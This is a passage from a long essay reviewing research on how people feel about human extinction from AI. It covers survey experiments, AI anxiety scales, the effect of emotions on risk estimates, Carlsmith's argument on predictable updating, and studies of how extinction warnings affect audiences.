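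The American sterilization result is also weaker than the British one. The share rose from 19% to 29%, but the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If sterilization made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis. The result matters here because, of the five versions, a world where nobody can have children is the closest to a peaceful handover to machines, in which the last people die of old age.

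Doubts about recovery could explain the control group's answers even if sympathy played no part. Suppose someone cares only about humanity's future but thinks that a world that had lost 80% of its people would probably never recover. She should say that the step to near-extinction is greater, because she thinks most of the future is already lost at that point. Schubert mentions such doubts in his talk, along with the possibility that people don't expect the future to be very good. In one preliminary survey, people expected it to be slightly worse than the present, though the 183 Americans expected it to be slightly better. The utopia version removes both doubts by promising a full recovery and a wonderful future, but Schubert warns that it was "a very strong manipulation".

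In both countries, participants who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's view, but nobody assigned participants to think carefully, and high scorers may differ from others in many ways.

### Extinction by machines

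None of the five versions mentions machines. The researchers deliberately left the cause of the catastrophe open and did not say whether anything would take humanity's place. An essay in Salon (2023) uses the term *final extinction* for humanity dying out and leaving no successors. Participants who read that a catastrophe kills 100% of the world's population presumably imagined final extinction. In the utopia version, they even read that all human knowledge and culture would be lost. If machines replaced us and continued our mathematics and music, some people might think less had been lost. Others might find it worse to be murdered by our own inventions than to be hit by an asteroid. We cannot learn from the experiment how common either reaction would be.

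*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 47.9% of Americans in a nationally representative 2023 survey agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. This result measures only how likely they think extinction is, not how they feel about it.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) later examined what people want to do about extinction in general, using five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American estimated the chance of extinction this century at 5%. Participants wanted society to devote far more resources to preventing it, but they thought the chance would have to be around 30% before it deserved to be the highest priority. Arguments did little to change how they ranked extinction against other issues. This is consistent with how easily Schubert's reminder changed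 people's answers, because someone can quickly change her mind about an unfamiliar puzzle and still keep her opinion about government spending.

People also seem to care about humanity's survival for its own sake. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* that people prefer a long future with a small population, such as one million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter future with more people alive at once. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that much of what we do now would lose its point if nobody came after us. To test whether machine successors would satisfy the preference for a long future, an experimenter could describe the same painless extinction to two groups and tell only one of them that machines would remember humanity and continue its work.

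### When the numbers stop mattering

A catastrophe with a hundred times as many victims often doesn't seem much worse to people, though we might expect it to if they judged catastrophes by sympathy. *Scope insensitivity* means that the value people put on something depends very little on how much of it there is. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the payment by only 10%.

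*Psychic numbing* may be an emotional cause of this. People's feelings about one death do not multiply with the number of deaths, and may even fade as the victims become a statistic. A man who cries over a photograph of one drowned child may feel nothing when he reads that floods have killed 10,000 people.

Numbing could also explain the control group's answers. If the deaths of 80% and of 100% of humanity both feel like the worst thing imaginable, then the step from no deaths to 80% accounts for nearly all of the felt badness. A person could feel a great deal for the victims, as Schubert and colleagues suppose people do, and still feel hardly anything extra for the last 1.6 billion of them, as the numbing account implies.

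In a 2008 chapter on biases in judging global risks, Yudkowsky observed that people switch to a detached way of thinking when the whole species is at stake. Someone who would never hurt a child may hear about a risk of human extinction and reply that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. She seems to forget that humanity includes every child she knows. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a related worry from Jason Matheny, who cites Yudkowsky and writes that we "may be poorly equipped to recognize or plan for extinction risks".

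Yudkowsky relied on his own experience of how people talk, and did not count how many talk this way. The 183 Americans don't seem detached, since most of them felt strongly that humanity must prevent extinction. But ticking 6 or 7 on a form takes no effort, and the same people might be much more flippant in conversation.

### Measuring distress about AI

AI distresses some people so much that it makes them ill, or at least miserable. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, tried to measure this distress in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. They distributed an English questionnaire through social media and analysed 300 responses. Its 13 yes-or-no statements came from an existing scale, with the phrase "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" added before each. The statements covered six concerns taken from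 the theologian Paul Tillich: death, fate, emptiness, meaninglessness, guilt and condemnation. The researchers reported that 96% of participants feared death and 93% were anxious about meaninglessness, and they warned of a potential "psychological pandemic".

There are good reasons to doubt these figures. The scale has two or three statements for each concern, and the researchers seem to have counted anyone who gave at least one anxious answer. The added phrase also may not have made people think about AI. The 47.7% of participants who did not know about recent AI such as ChatGPT scored an average of 8.62 out of 13, almost the same as the 8.65 of those who had tried it, so many participants were probably reporting how they felt about death and fate in general. No comparison group answered the statements without the phrase.

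The phrase about AI also produces some very odd sentences. When it was placed before "I know life has meaning", 82% of participants answered no. Confusion seems a more likely explanation than four fifths of them having lost their belief that life has meaning. The paper's tables also contradict each other. One lists 211 single participants and another lists 211 married ones, so its comparisons by marital status are unreliable.

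One result does fit the earlier evidence about threats to livelihood. Participants who strongly agreed that AI might soon replace them at work scored 9.35 on average, while those who strongly disagreed scored 5.85. Fear for one's job may grow into a wider anxiety about one's purpose, or generally anxious people may also be more likely to worry about their jobs.

Even a perfect questionnaire could not have shown how common this anxiety is in Saudi Arabia, because the researchers used a convenience sample, made up of whoever was easy to reach. For example, if 200 of every 1,000 adults in a city are anxious about AI, and 40% of the anxious adults but only 10% of the others answer a survey about AI anxiety, then 80 anxious people and 80 others respond. The survey would find that 50% are anxious when the true figure is 20%. Collecting more responses in the same way would narrow the margin of error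 around 50% but would not bring the estimate closer to 20%.

To estimate how common a view is, researchers need to select people at random, so that feelings about AI don't affect who is invited. For example, Rainie and Anderson (2024), in *A New Age of Enlightenment?*, used a probability-based panel to poll the American public. Schubert and colleagues recruited their British participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, so 23% is not a reliable estimate for Britain. Their comparisons between versions are more trustworthy because participants were assigned to versions at random.

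In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review of the research, Jo (2026) regards AI anxiety as a stress response that can make existing problems worse, and concludes that it is not a distinct psychiatric diagnosis. Jo divides it into five kinds of worry: keeping up with the technology, losing one's job or role, losing control to systems one doesn't trust, the boundary between humans and machines, and the survival of humanity.

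Researchers usually measure this anxiety by asking people to rate themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Jo presents as representative, covers learning, job displacement, humanlike AI and "sociotechnical blind spots", such as people becoming too dependent on AI. None of these is about extinction, so a high score doesn't mean that someone fears the end of humanity. Evidence that AI anxiety harms people is limited. In one study of 217 Romanian adults, AI-related stress accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety symptoms, but the researchers measured both at the same time, so they could not tell which caused which. Jo notes that most research has covered students, workers and technology users, and calls for studies of whole populations to establish how common AI anxiety is.

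Jo recommends cognitive behavioural therapy, among other treatments. The therapist helps the patient to examine catastrophic thoughts and may encourage her to use AI tools for simple tasks until they seem less threatening. This could work well for an accountant who is afraid of new software, but it is less suitable for someone who fears extinction, because she can't learn whether a later system could kill everyone by summarising documents with a chatbot. Jo also wants clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the threat. They will struggle to do this for extinction, because experts disagree widely about the risk. But they can find out whether she sleeps, works and sees her friends, and help her with those things without deciding whether her estimate of the risk is too high.

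### Hope and despair

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied anxiety about AI by observing what people said and did, rather than by using a questionnaire. She recorded incidents of fear and related them to the surrounding culture. She calls this approach an "anthropology of anxiety".

Singler found what she calls existential hope at a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain. The 50 to 60 people there were mostly young men studying philosophy or science. One speaker told them they had a strong ethical duty to phase out suffering in all sentient beings, and the audience discussed whether the people who achieved this would still be recognisably human. The mood was optimistic, but Singler thinks anxiety lay behind it. The speakers contrasted their utopia with what was wrong with the present, and urged the audience to act quickly.

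She found existential despair on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, where she read discussions without joining in. Her main example is Roko's Basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment named after the member who posted it. Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who knew it was possible but did not help create it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. Reading the argument would therefore put a person in danger. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers.

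Roko's readers feared a personal fate, possibly worse than death, rather than extinction. This fear could affect people's life plans. In 2018, a Twitter user wrote that they would choose not to have children if an AI was going to make every future child suffer this way.

Singler can describe reactions that a yes-or-no scale would miss. For instance, when Boston Dynamics released a video of a humanoid robot doing parkour, many people joked about the *Terminator* films, and some of the jokes were plainly nervous. But deciding which jokes express fear takes interpretation. If hope and despair are both signs of anxiety, it is also unclear what someone without anxiety would have said. Singler chose the conference and the forum because they illustrate contrasting attitudes to the future, so we cannot infer from them how common either attitude is among people who never attend such conferences or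 read such forums.

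## How feelings change estimates of probability

How horrible the end of humanity would be is a separate question from how likely it is, but people's feelings about an outcome often affect how likely it seems to them. Psychologists have studied several ways this happens, some of which raise estimates of danger and some of which lower them. We therefore can't infer from someone's strong feelings about AI whether her p(doom) is too high or too low.

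### Liking, disliking and perceived risk

People who use the *affect heuristic* judge how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. For example, someone asked about the dangers of nuclear power could try to recall accident statistics, but consulting their general impression of it is much quicker. If they are then asked about its benefits, they can consult the same impression.

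Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, used this idea to explain why people who think a technology is very beneficial tend to think its risks are low, and vice versa. This is puzzling because societies usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so in the real world risk and benefit probably tend to go together.

The researchers expected people in a hurry to rely more on their feelings. They asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to pesticides. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the others could take as long as they liked. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings. A negative correlation means that students who saw more benefit tended to see less risk. The average was −0.37 under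 time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcohol, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and close to zero without it. Four of the 23 items, including mobile phones, showed the opposite pattern.

In a second experiment, more than 200 students in Oregon rated three technologies on 10-point scales, read a paragraph about each, and rated them again. One group read that nuclear power has a good safety record and that regulators monitor it closely. The group's average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, as one would expect. Its average rating of the benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, even though the paragraph had not mentioned any benefits.

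Across all the groups and technologies, the paragraphs changed the rating they were meant to change only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23%, and otherwise stayed the same. The overall pattern seems reliable, since *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two larger studies that also found a strong negative relationship between perceived risks and benefits. But Finucane and colleagues did not measure the students' feelings, and they admit that reasoning could have played a part. For example, a student who learns that the government has inspectors at every nuclear plant might infer that it considers nuclear power worth the trouble.

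The ratings also mix two of the three questions about extinction. When a student lowers her rating of a risk, she may think accidents are less likely, less harmful, or both. So the experiments do not directly show that feelings change anyone's estimates of probability.

If people do use the affect heuristic for AI, it will mislead them about how AI's usefulness relates to its danger. Someone who reads that AI has helped to cure a disease will probably like AI more, and might then think it less likely to destroy us. But a machine that is better at biology is also more dangerous if its aims conflict with ours, so the news should, if anything, slightly raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Similarly, someone disgusted by AI-generated pictures may conclude that AI is both dangerous and useless, although a machine with so little ability would have great difficulty taking over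 the world.

*Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 159 Americans about the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself. The researchers asked participants how much they feared the singularity, how they felt about it in general, what consequences they expected, and what they thought of AI. More fearful participants expected worse consequences (a correlation of 0.51) and had less favourable attitudes to AI (−0.30).

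This study does not support a causal claim, as the researchers acknowledge. They asked all the questions at one time and did not try to make anyone more or less afraid. Fear may have made participants expect bad consequences, but expecting bad consequences is also a reason to be afraid. The questions also overlap. One statement in the fear questionnaire, about being concerned that AI will "surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable", is partly a forecast.

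The researchers also fitted a statistical model in which feelings influence expected consequences, which then influence attitudes. Oddly, the total effect of fear on attitudes in this model was positive (0.317), so among people with the same general feelings about the singularity, the more fearful ones liked AI more. This may be because people who fear the singularity mostly also have bad feelings about it. Once the model accounts for those feelings, it is hard to say what the remaining differences in fear represent, so the result doesn't show that frightening people would make them like AI. To test whether fear raises p(doom), an experimenter could frighten half the participants with something unrelated to AI, such as a horror film, and then ask everyone for an estimate.

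### The opposite effects of fear and anger

People's estimates of risk depend on which emotion they feel, not only on whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and preferred risky ones. The angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The pattern appeared both in people who were already fearful or angry and in people who were made to feel that way for the experiment.

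Researchers explain the different effects of fear and anger on estimates of risk by the judgements that come with each emotion. A frightened person feels uncertain about what will happen and unable to control it, while an angry person typically feels sure about what happened and able to do something about it. These impressions carry over to other questions, so the angry person also feels in control of dangers that have nothing to do with her anger. According to *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017), anger affects behaviour as well as estimates. In one experiment, researchers made some people angry and others afraid, and the angry people took more risks in a gambling task.

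The largest test, *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of this gap.

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's studies with 780 Americans and got mixed results. They did not repeat the study in which the emotions were induced. They confirmed the predictions for optimism in general, for positive events and for ambiguous events, but not for negative events or for people's willingness to take risks. The theory's predictions also failed for hope, which the original studies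 had not tested. Chambers (2024) recommended the replication after peer review, in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*.

This matters for AI because human extinction is a negative event. The terrorism study did find an effect on estimates of a negative event, but its participants had just seen what terrorists could do, so it is uncertain whether anger would lower anyone's p(doom). If it does, someone who is angry at AI companies might give a lower estimate than someone who is only afraid of their products, even if both go to the same protest. Some people, like Kokotajlo, report both emotions at once, and we can't learn much about them from studies that compare fear with anger.

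### Probability neglect

Feelings can also change how much weight people give to a probability, even if their estimate of it stays the same. In *probability neglect*, people feel so strongly about an outcome that they react to its possibility and pay little attention to how likely it is.

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) compared prizes that arouse strong feelings, such as a kiss, with prizes that don't, such as cash. People preferred the cash when they could have either prize for certain, but preferred the kiss when they had only a small chance of winning.

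This reversal conflicts with standard theories of choice. According to those theories, people multiply the value of a prize, V, by a weight, w, which depends only on the probability of winning. The preference for certain cash shows that

V(cash) > V(kiss)

If a small chance has the same weight for both prizes, then multiplying both sides by it changes nothing:

w × V(cash) > w × V(kiss)

People should therefore still prefer the cash. They chose the kiss, so the small chance must have had more weight when the prize was a kiss. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* concludes that the curve relating weight to probability is more S-shaped for outcomes that arouse strong feelings. The curve rises steeply when an impossible outcome becomes barely possible, and again when a likely outcome becomes certain. In between, it is fairly flat, so a change in the odds makes little difference to how people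 feel.

Human extinction arouses strong feelings in most people who think about it, so we might expect them to react to a 2% chance of it much as they would to a 20% chance. This resembles scope insensitivity, except that people neglect the probability instead of the number of victims. They would be right to take a 2% chance of extinction very seriously, but they might see little point in a policy that reduced the risk from 20% to 2%, because they would feel almost as frightened afterwards.

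The researchers told people the odds, so their results are about choices and do not show that feelings distort estimates. But with AI, nobody can tell us the odds, and someone who has to estimate them might rely on how much dread she feels. If she would feel the same dread at 2% and at 20%, it can't help her choose between them.

### Wishful thinking, avoidance and unfamiliar dangers

Several other effects of emotion make people underestimate danger. *Wishful thinking* means believing something because one wants it to be true. Turing's "Heads in the Sand" objection is an extreme example, but people can also do it without noticing. A man who hopes that AI is harmless may check an alarming argument carefully for mistakes and accept a reassuring one after reading only the headline. Even if he is right about every mistake he finds, he will end up too optimistic, because he never looked for mistakes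 in the reassuring arguments.

People who expect the worst can have the opposite double standard. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once overheard someone worried about AI say, more or less, that he would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". By this standard, the results of experiments could make him more worried but not less.

Wishful thinking may also push estimates for different premises of the argument for catastrophe in opposite directions. Someone who longs for a machine that can cure her illness wants machines to exceed human abilities soon, and doesn't want their aims to conflict with ours. If she believes what she wishes, she will overestimate the probability of the first and underestimate the probability of the second. Her p(doom) could end up too high or too low, depending on which error is larger.

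Avoiding distressing information can produce a biased estimate even when a person reasons perfectly about everything she reads. Suppose a woman starts with a credence of 10% in catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. Ten equally good reports then appear. Five are alarming and should each double her odds, and five are reassuring and should each halve them. If she reads them all, she ends up back at 10%. But if she can't bear to open three of the alarming reports, she ends up with odds of 1 to 72, or about 1.4%. She can correct this without reading the three reports, as long as she remembers that she skipped them because they looked like bad news.

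Someone who has no influence over AI and lies awake after every article about it may reasonably decide to stop reading them. That is a decision about what to do, and she shouldn't treat the peace of mind it brings as evidence that the danger has passed.

A danger can also fail to arouse fear because nobody has ever experienced anything like it. Feelings are often a good guide to familiar dangers, and *Risk as Analysis* describes how they might help us respond quickly in an uncertain world. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose theory Finucane and her colleagues draw on, thinks that a lifetime of learning attaches good and bad feelings to our images of things, and that people who lack these associations because of brain damage make worse decisions. A child who has burned her hand on a stove will be wary of it without having to estimate any probabilities. But nobody has been harmed by a superintelligent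 machine, so if Damasio is right, we shouldn't expect the thought of one to alarm us much, whatever the risk.

Carlsmith's own experience fits this explanation. He found the arguments about AI convincing enough to take seriously, but he didn't feel afraid. He pictured charred cities when he thought about nuclear war and body bags when he thought about pandemics. For AI, he could only think of tiny robots, which he wasn't good at imagining. He once asked a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute how to picture an AI killing them, and the colleague answered "whirling knives".

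At first, Carlsmith took his lack of fear as a sign that something might be wrong with the arguments, since people sometimes sense a problem that their reasoning has missed. He still thinks this can happen but now trusts his gut less on this subject, partly because people also seem to doubt, at a gut level, that they will die. The researcher Katja Grace told him that abstraction is "a thing about your mind, and not the world". She compared calling AI risk abstract to calling the Second World War abstract in 1935.

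### Carlsmith on predictable updating

In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues point out that most theories of choice assume that people work out how likely and how desirable each outcome is and then combine the two. They argue that feelings have their own influence on choices. A person's fear can therefore fail to match her stated estimate of the risk. Carlsmith's did, and in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) he asks what a person should do if she expects her fear to catch up with her estimate later.

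Carlsmith starts with the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, when many people tried the model, were impressed, and became much more worried about AI. That makes sense for people who hadn't expected AI to improve so fast. But others who had expected it also became more worried. He thinks this second group should have been more worried from the start.

His argument depends on a basic rule of probability. Let H be the hypothesis that AI will cause a catastrophe, and let E be some evidence that may turn up, such as a frighteningly capable new model. P(H|E) is the probability of H given that E turns up. Since E either turns up or doesn't,

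P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not-E) × P(H|not-E)

In words, a person's credence today should be the average of the credences she might rightly have later, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each. Suppose she is 90% sure that she will see evidence that would rightly raise her credence to 40%. Then

P(H) = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × P(H|not-E) = 0.36 + 0.1 × P(H|not-E)

The last term can't be negative, so her current credence must be at least 36%. If she says it is 5%, at least one of her numbers is wrong. Perhaps she is less likely to see the evidence than she thinks, or it should change her credence less than she expects. Otherwise, 5% is too low.

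The double standard that Carlsmith overheard breaks the rule. If seeing E would raise her credence, then not seeing E must lower it, because today's credence is the average of her possible later credences. Someone who becomes more worried when a model deceives its users has to become at least a little less worried when it doesn't.

Carlsmith thinks people go wrong because they estimate P(H|E) from a distance, when the evidence doesn't frighten them yet. He gives the example of GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Someone might be 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". The table shows her credence in doom as she judges it in advance and as she would judge it with the model in front of her.

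| How she judges | If GPT-6 is scary smart | If it isn't | Overall credence now |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| With the model in front of her | 50% | 10% | 42% |

If her later reaction is the right one, she should already be at 42%. Her inconsistency could also lose her money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if doom occurs, and someone could collect the money. She expects the ticket to be worth only $20 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, so she agrees to sell it for $30 in that case. When the model arrives and is scary smart, her credence jumps to 50%. She now thinks the ticket is worth $50, but she has to sell it for $30.

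Carlsmith believes he made this mistake. In a 2021 report on AI risk, he estimated a 5% chance of doom by 2070 and a 65% chance that someone would build sufficiently advanced AI by then. If doom requires such AI, these figures imply a probability of about 8% once it exists (0.05 / 0.65). Faced with machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would have to feel 92% sure that everything would be fine. He realised that he would be far more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

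The same rule limits how likely a person should think it is that her credence will rise by a large factor. Suppose her credence is p, and she thinks there is a probability q that it will rise to at least x times p. Her average future credence is then at least qxp. Since this average has to equal p, q can't be more than 1/x. So she should never think it more than 50% likely that her credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will increase tenfold.

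These limits are strict for people with extreme views. LeCun's published p(doom) is below 0.01%, so he should think there is less than a 1% chance that his estimate will ever reach 1%. Yampolskiy's is 99.9%, which leaves 0.1% for survival, so he should think there is at most a 10% chance that he will ever put survival at 1%. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who puts doom below one in a thousand because the argument has not appeared in a journal like *Nature*. If the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that it will, and that this would raise his estimate above 1%, his estimate should already be higher than one in a thousand.

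### When a predictable rise is not a mistake

People can follow this rule and still predict the direction in which their credence will probably move, though some think the rule forbids this. Carlsmith explains that someone who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make her more confident. She still can't raise her credence in advance, because the likely small increase is balanced by a 1% chance that the newspaper will reduce her credence to zero.

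Usually, we should expect new evidence to support what we already believe, since we think it is true. Someone who thinks doom is unlikely should therefore generally expect to become less worried over time. But there are exceptions, and Carlsmith borrows one from Grace. You are in a boat, and you are 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so you put your chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell you so. You should expect not to see the sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. So without making any mistake, you will probably become more worried, even though you will probably survive.

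The argument for AI catastrophe has a similar structure. The woman in the invented example near the start multiplied three probabilities to reach 10%, and the first was a 0.8 chance that machines would exceed human abilities. If that happens and she learns nothing about the machines' aims or power, the 0.8 becomes 1 and her estimate should rise to 12.5%. She can predict this small rise without having made an error. But if she expects her estimate to jump to 50%, the arrival of capable machines isn't enough to explain it. Either she also expects to learn something alarming about their aims or power, or her other two figures are too low, or she will be overreacting.

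The rule can't tell her which of these is true, and this seems to me the biggest gap in using it to diagnose complacency.

Carlsmith agrees that a man who knows he will panic on a plane shouldn't raise his estimate of the probability of a crash beforehand. P(H|E), the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence, is the credence that the evidence justifies, which may differ greatly from the number he would give during turbulence.

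Carlsmith admits that deciding whether to trust one's future fear is a judgement call. He tends to trust his own, because his future self will have seen more. He also thinks some things are hard to grasp from a distance, as when a soldier at the front understands what a casualty is in a way that a journalist with the correct count may not.

A soldier can tell us how bad a casualty is, but that doesn't make him better than a journalist at counting casualties. Similarly, a person who meets a very capable machine may become more afraid because she finally understands what she could lose, while her estimate of the risk stays the same. If she can foresee becoming more afraid, that suggests her present estimate is too low only if her estimate would rise along with her fear and the evidence would justify the rise.

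Research on affect gives some reason to doubt that gut reactions always track the evidence. In April 2023, Carlsmith saw a paper describing a simulated village where 25 AI characters held a Valentine's Day party. He immediately felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, although he had long expected to see something like this. He concludes that he should have had this reaction earlier. But perhaps he reacted too strongly, because the charming picture of the village made the idea more vivid. One way to check is to write down in advance what a demonstration will probably show and how far that should change one's mind. If the demonstration goes as expected but one's credence rises much more than planned, either the advance judgement or the reaction was wrong, and one can look for the reason.

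People can also react too little when they see something up close. Carlsmith notes that they quickly get used to new technology. When a machine does what they had feared, they are still sitting in the same apartment, and it is hard to believe that this is the future that frightened them. But he doesn't dismiss all such calm as a bias, because if he trusts his future self when it is more afraid, he also has to trust it when it is less afraid.

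The rule is also hard to apply to real people, who rarely have precise credences. Carlsmith imagines someone who has to give a probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes her mind to one in 10⁴⁰. According to the rule, she should have been almost certain that she would never make such a large change, but it would be silly to call her irrational, because she had just made up a very small number. Carlsmith also finds that his worry about AI varies from day to day, and Grace suggests that this may be because people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once.

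For this reason, he advises people not to keep an old estimate just to be consistent. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now finds 10% more reasonable should say "oops" and move to 10%, even if nothing that happened in between could justify such a big change.

### The costs of making the gut agree with the head

Carlsmith wants people to take future dangers seriously before they see them, but he warns that making horrible things vivid isn't good for everyone. A student replied with *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*. About six months earlier, the student had accepted on a gut level that they would die one day, probably sooner than they would like, as well as what they already believed about AI. They became depressed, lost much of their motivation to work, postponed exams and thought less clearly. They also cared less about helping others and more about saving themselves.

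The student examined their beliefs about AI more closely and thought their views on AI safety had improved somewhat. But they considered this improvement too small to outweigh the downsides, and felt that their ability to form true beliefs had worsened overall.

This is the experience of one student, who had a history of obsessive rumination and was having other difficulties at the time. The student had always been good at acting on beliefs without feeling them, and so had less to gain than most people from trying to feel them. The fear of death and the fear of AI arrived together, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from the fear of AI. Still, the case shows that trying to feel a danger more strongly can make someone worse at thinking about it.

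Carlsmith replied that what one should believe is a separate question from how to deal with one's gut in practice. His rule doesn't require anyone to feel afraid. A person can write down what evidence she expects, how likely it is and how much it should change her mind, and then do the multiplication. The hard part is estimating P(H|E), the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, without the feelings she would have if she saw that evidence. But if she has repeatedly become more worried after seeing models that were no better than she had predicted, and still thinks on reflection that she was right to worry more, she has some reason to raise her estimate now.

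## What frightening messages do to audiences

The student who replied to Carlsmith tried to feel the danger on purpose, but most people first come across it in a headline, article or talk by somebody who wants them to worry. In experiments, warnings about extinction generally make people somewhat more worried about AI, and don't seem to make them less worried about the harm it already does. It is much less clear whether people then act on that worry.

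### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts from problems such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and some add that this suits the technology companies. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the distraction hypothesis. They tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States.

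Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, except for a control group that read none. Depending on the group, the headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, or described its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI is of causing catastrophes, present harms and benefits, how likely each outcome is within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened.

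The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed their ratings of present harms.

| What participants rated about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
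| Capability | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May 2024 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May 2024 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The researchers adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, three or four would probably pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Six of the seven changes in the table are increases, the opposite of what distraction would cause, though only one of these increases is significant. The one decrease, in perceived impact in May, narrowly missed significance and did not appear again in the larger June experiment. Hoes and Gilardi therefore seem right that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

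Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to cause them, yet they rated the impact of both about the same. If they took "catastrophes" to include the end of humanity, this may be another case of scope insensitivity.

The clearest effect in these experiments was on perceived capability, which the researchers measured with their least clear question. They asked how likely participants thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They later realised that the answers might mix likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions. We therefore can't treat the quarter-point rise as a rise in p(doom).

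The ratings also let people express more worry about one risk without expressing less about another. Institutions often have to choose between risks, since a parliamentary committee that spends its afternoon on extinction can't spend it on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

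### The Harvard event

In March 2026, an audience at Harvard University spent about an hour on the subject, compared with the minute or two it takes to read five headlines. Soares talked for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models may be better at interpreting human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

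In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report the results of an anonymous poll taken before and after the event. Attendees' median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the change look bigger than it was. Participants chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, so it had to jump by 20 points or not move at all. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 chose the same range again, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

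People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their answers more. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

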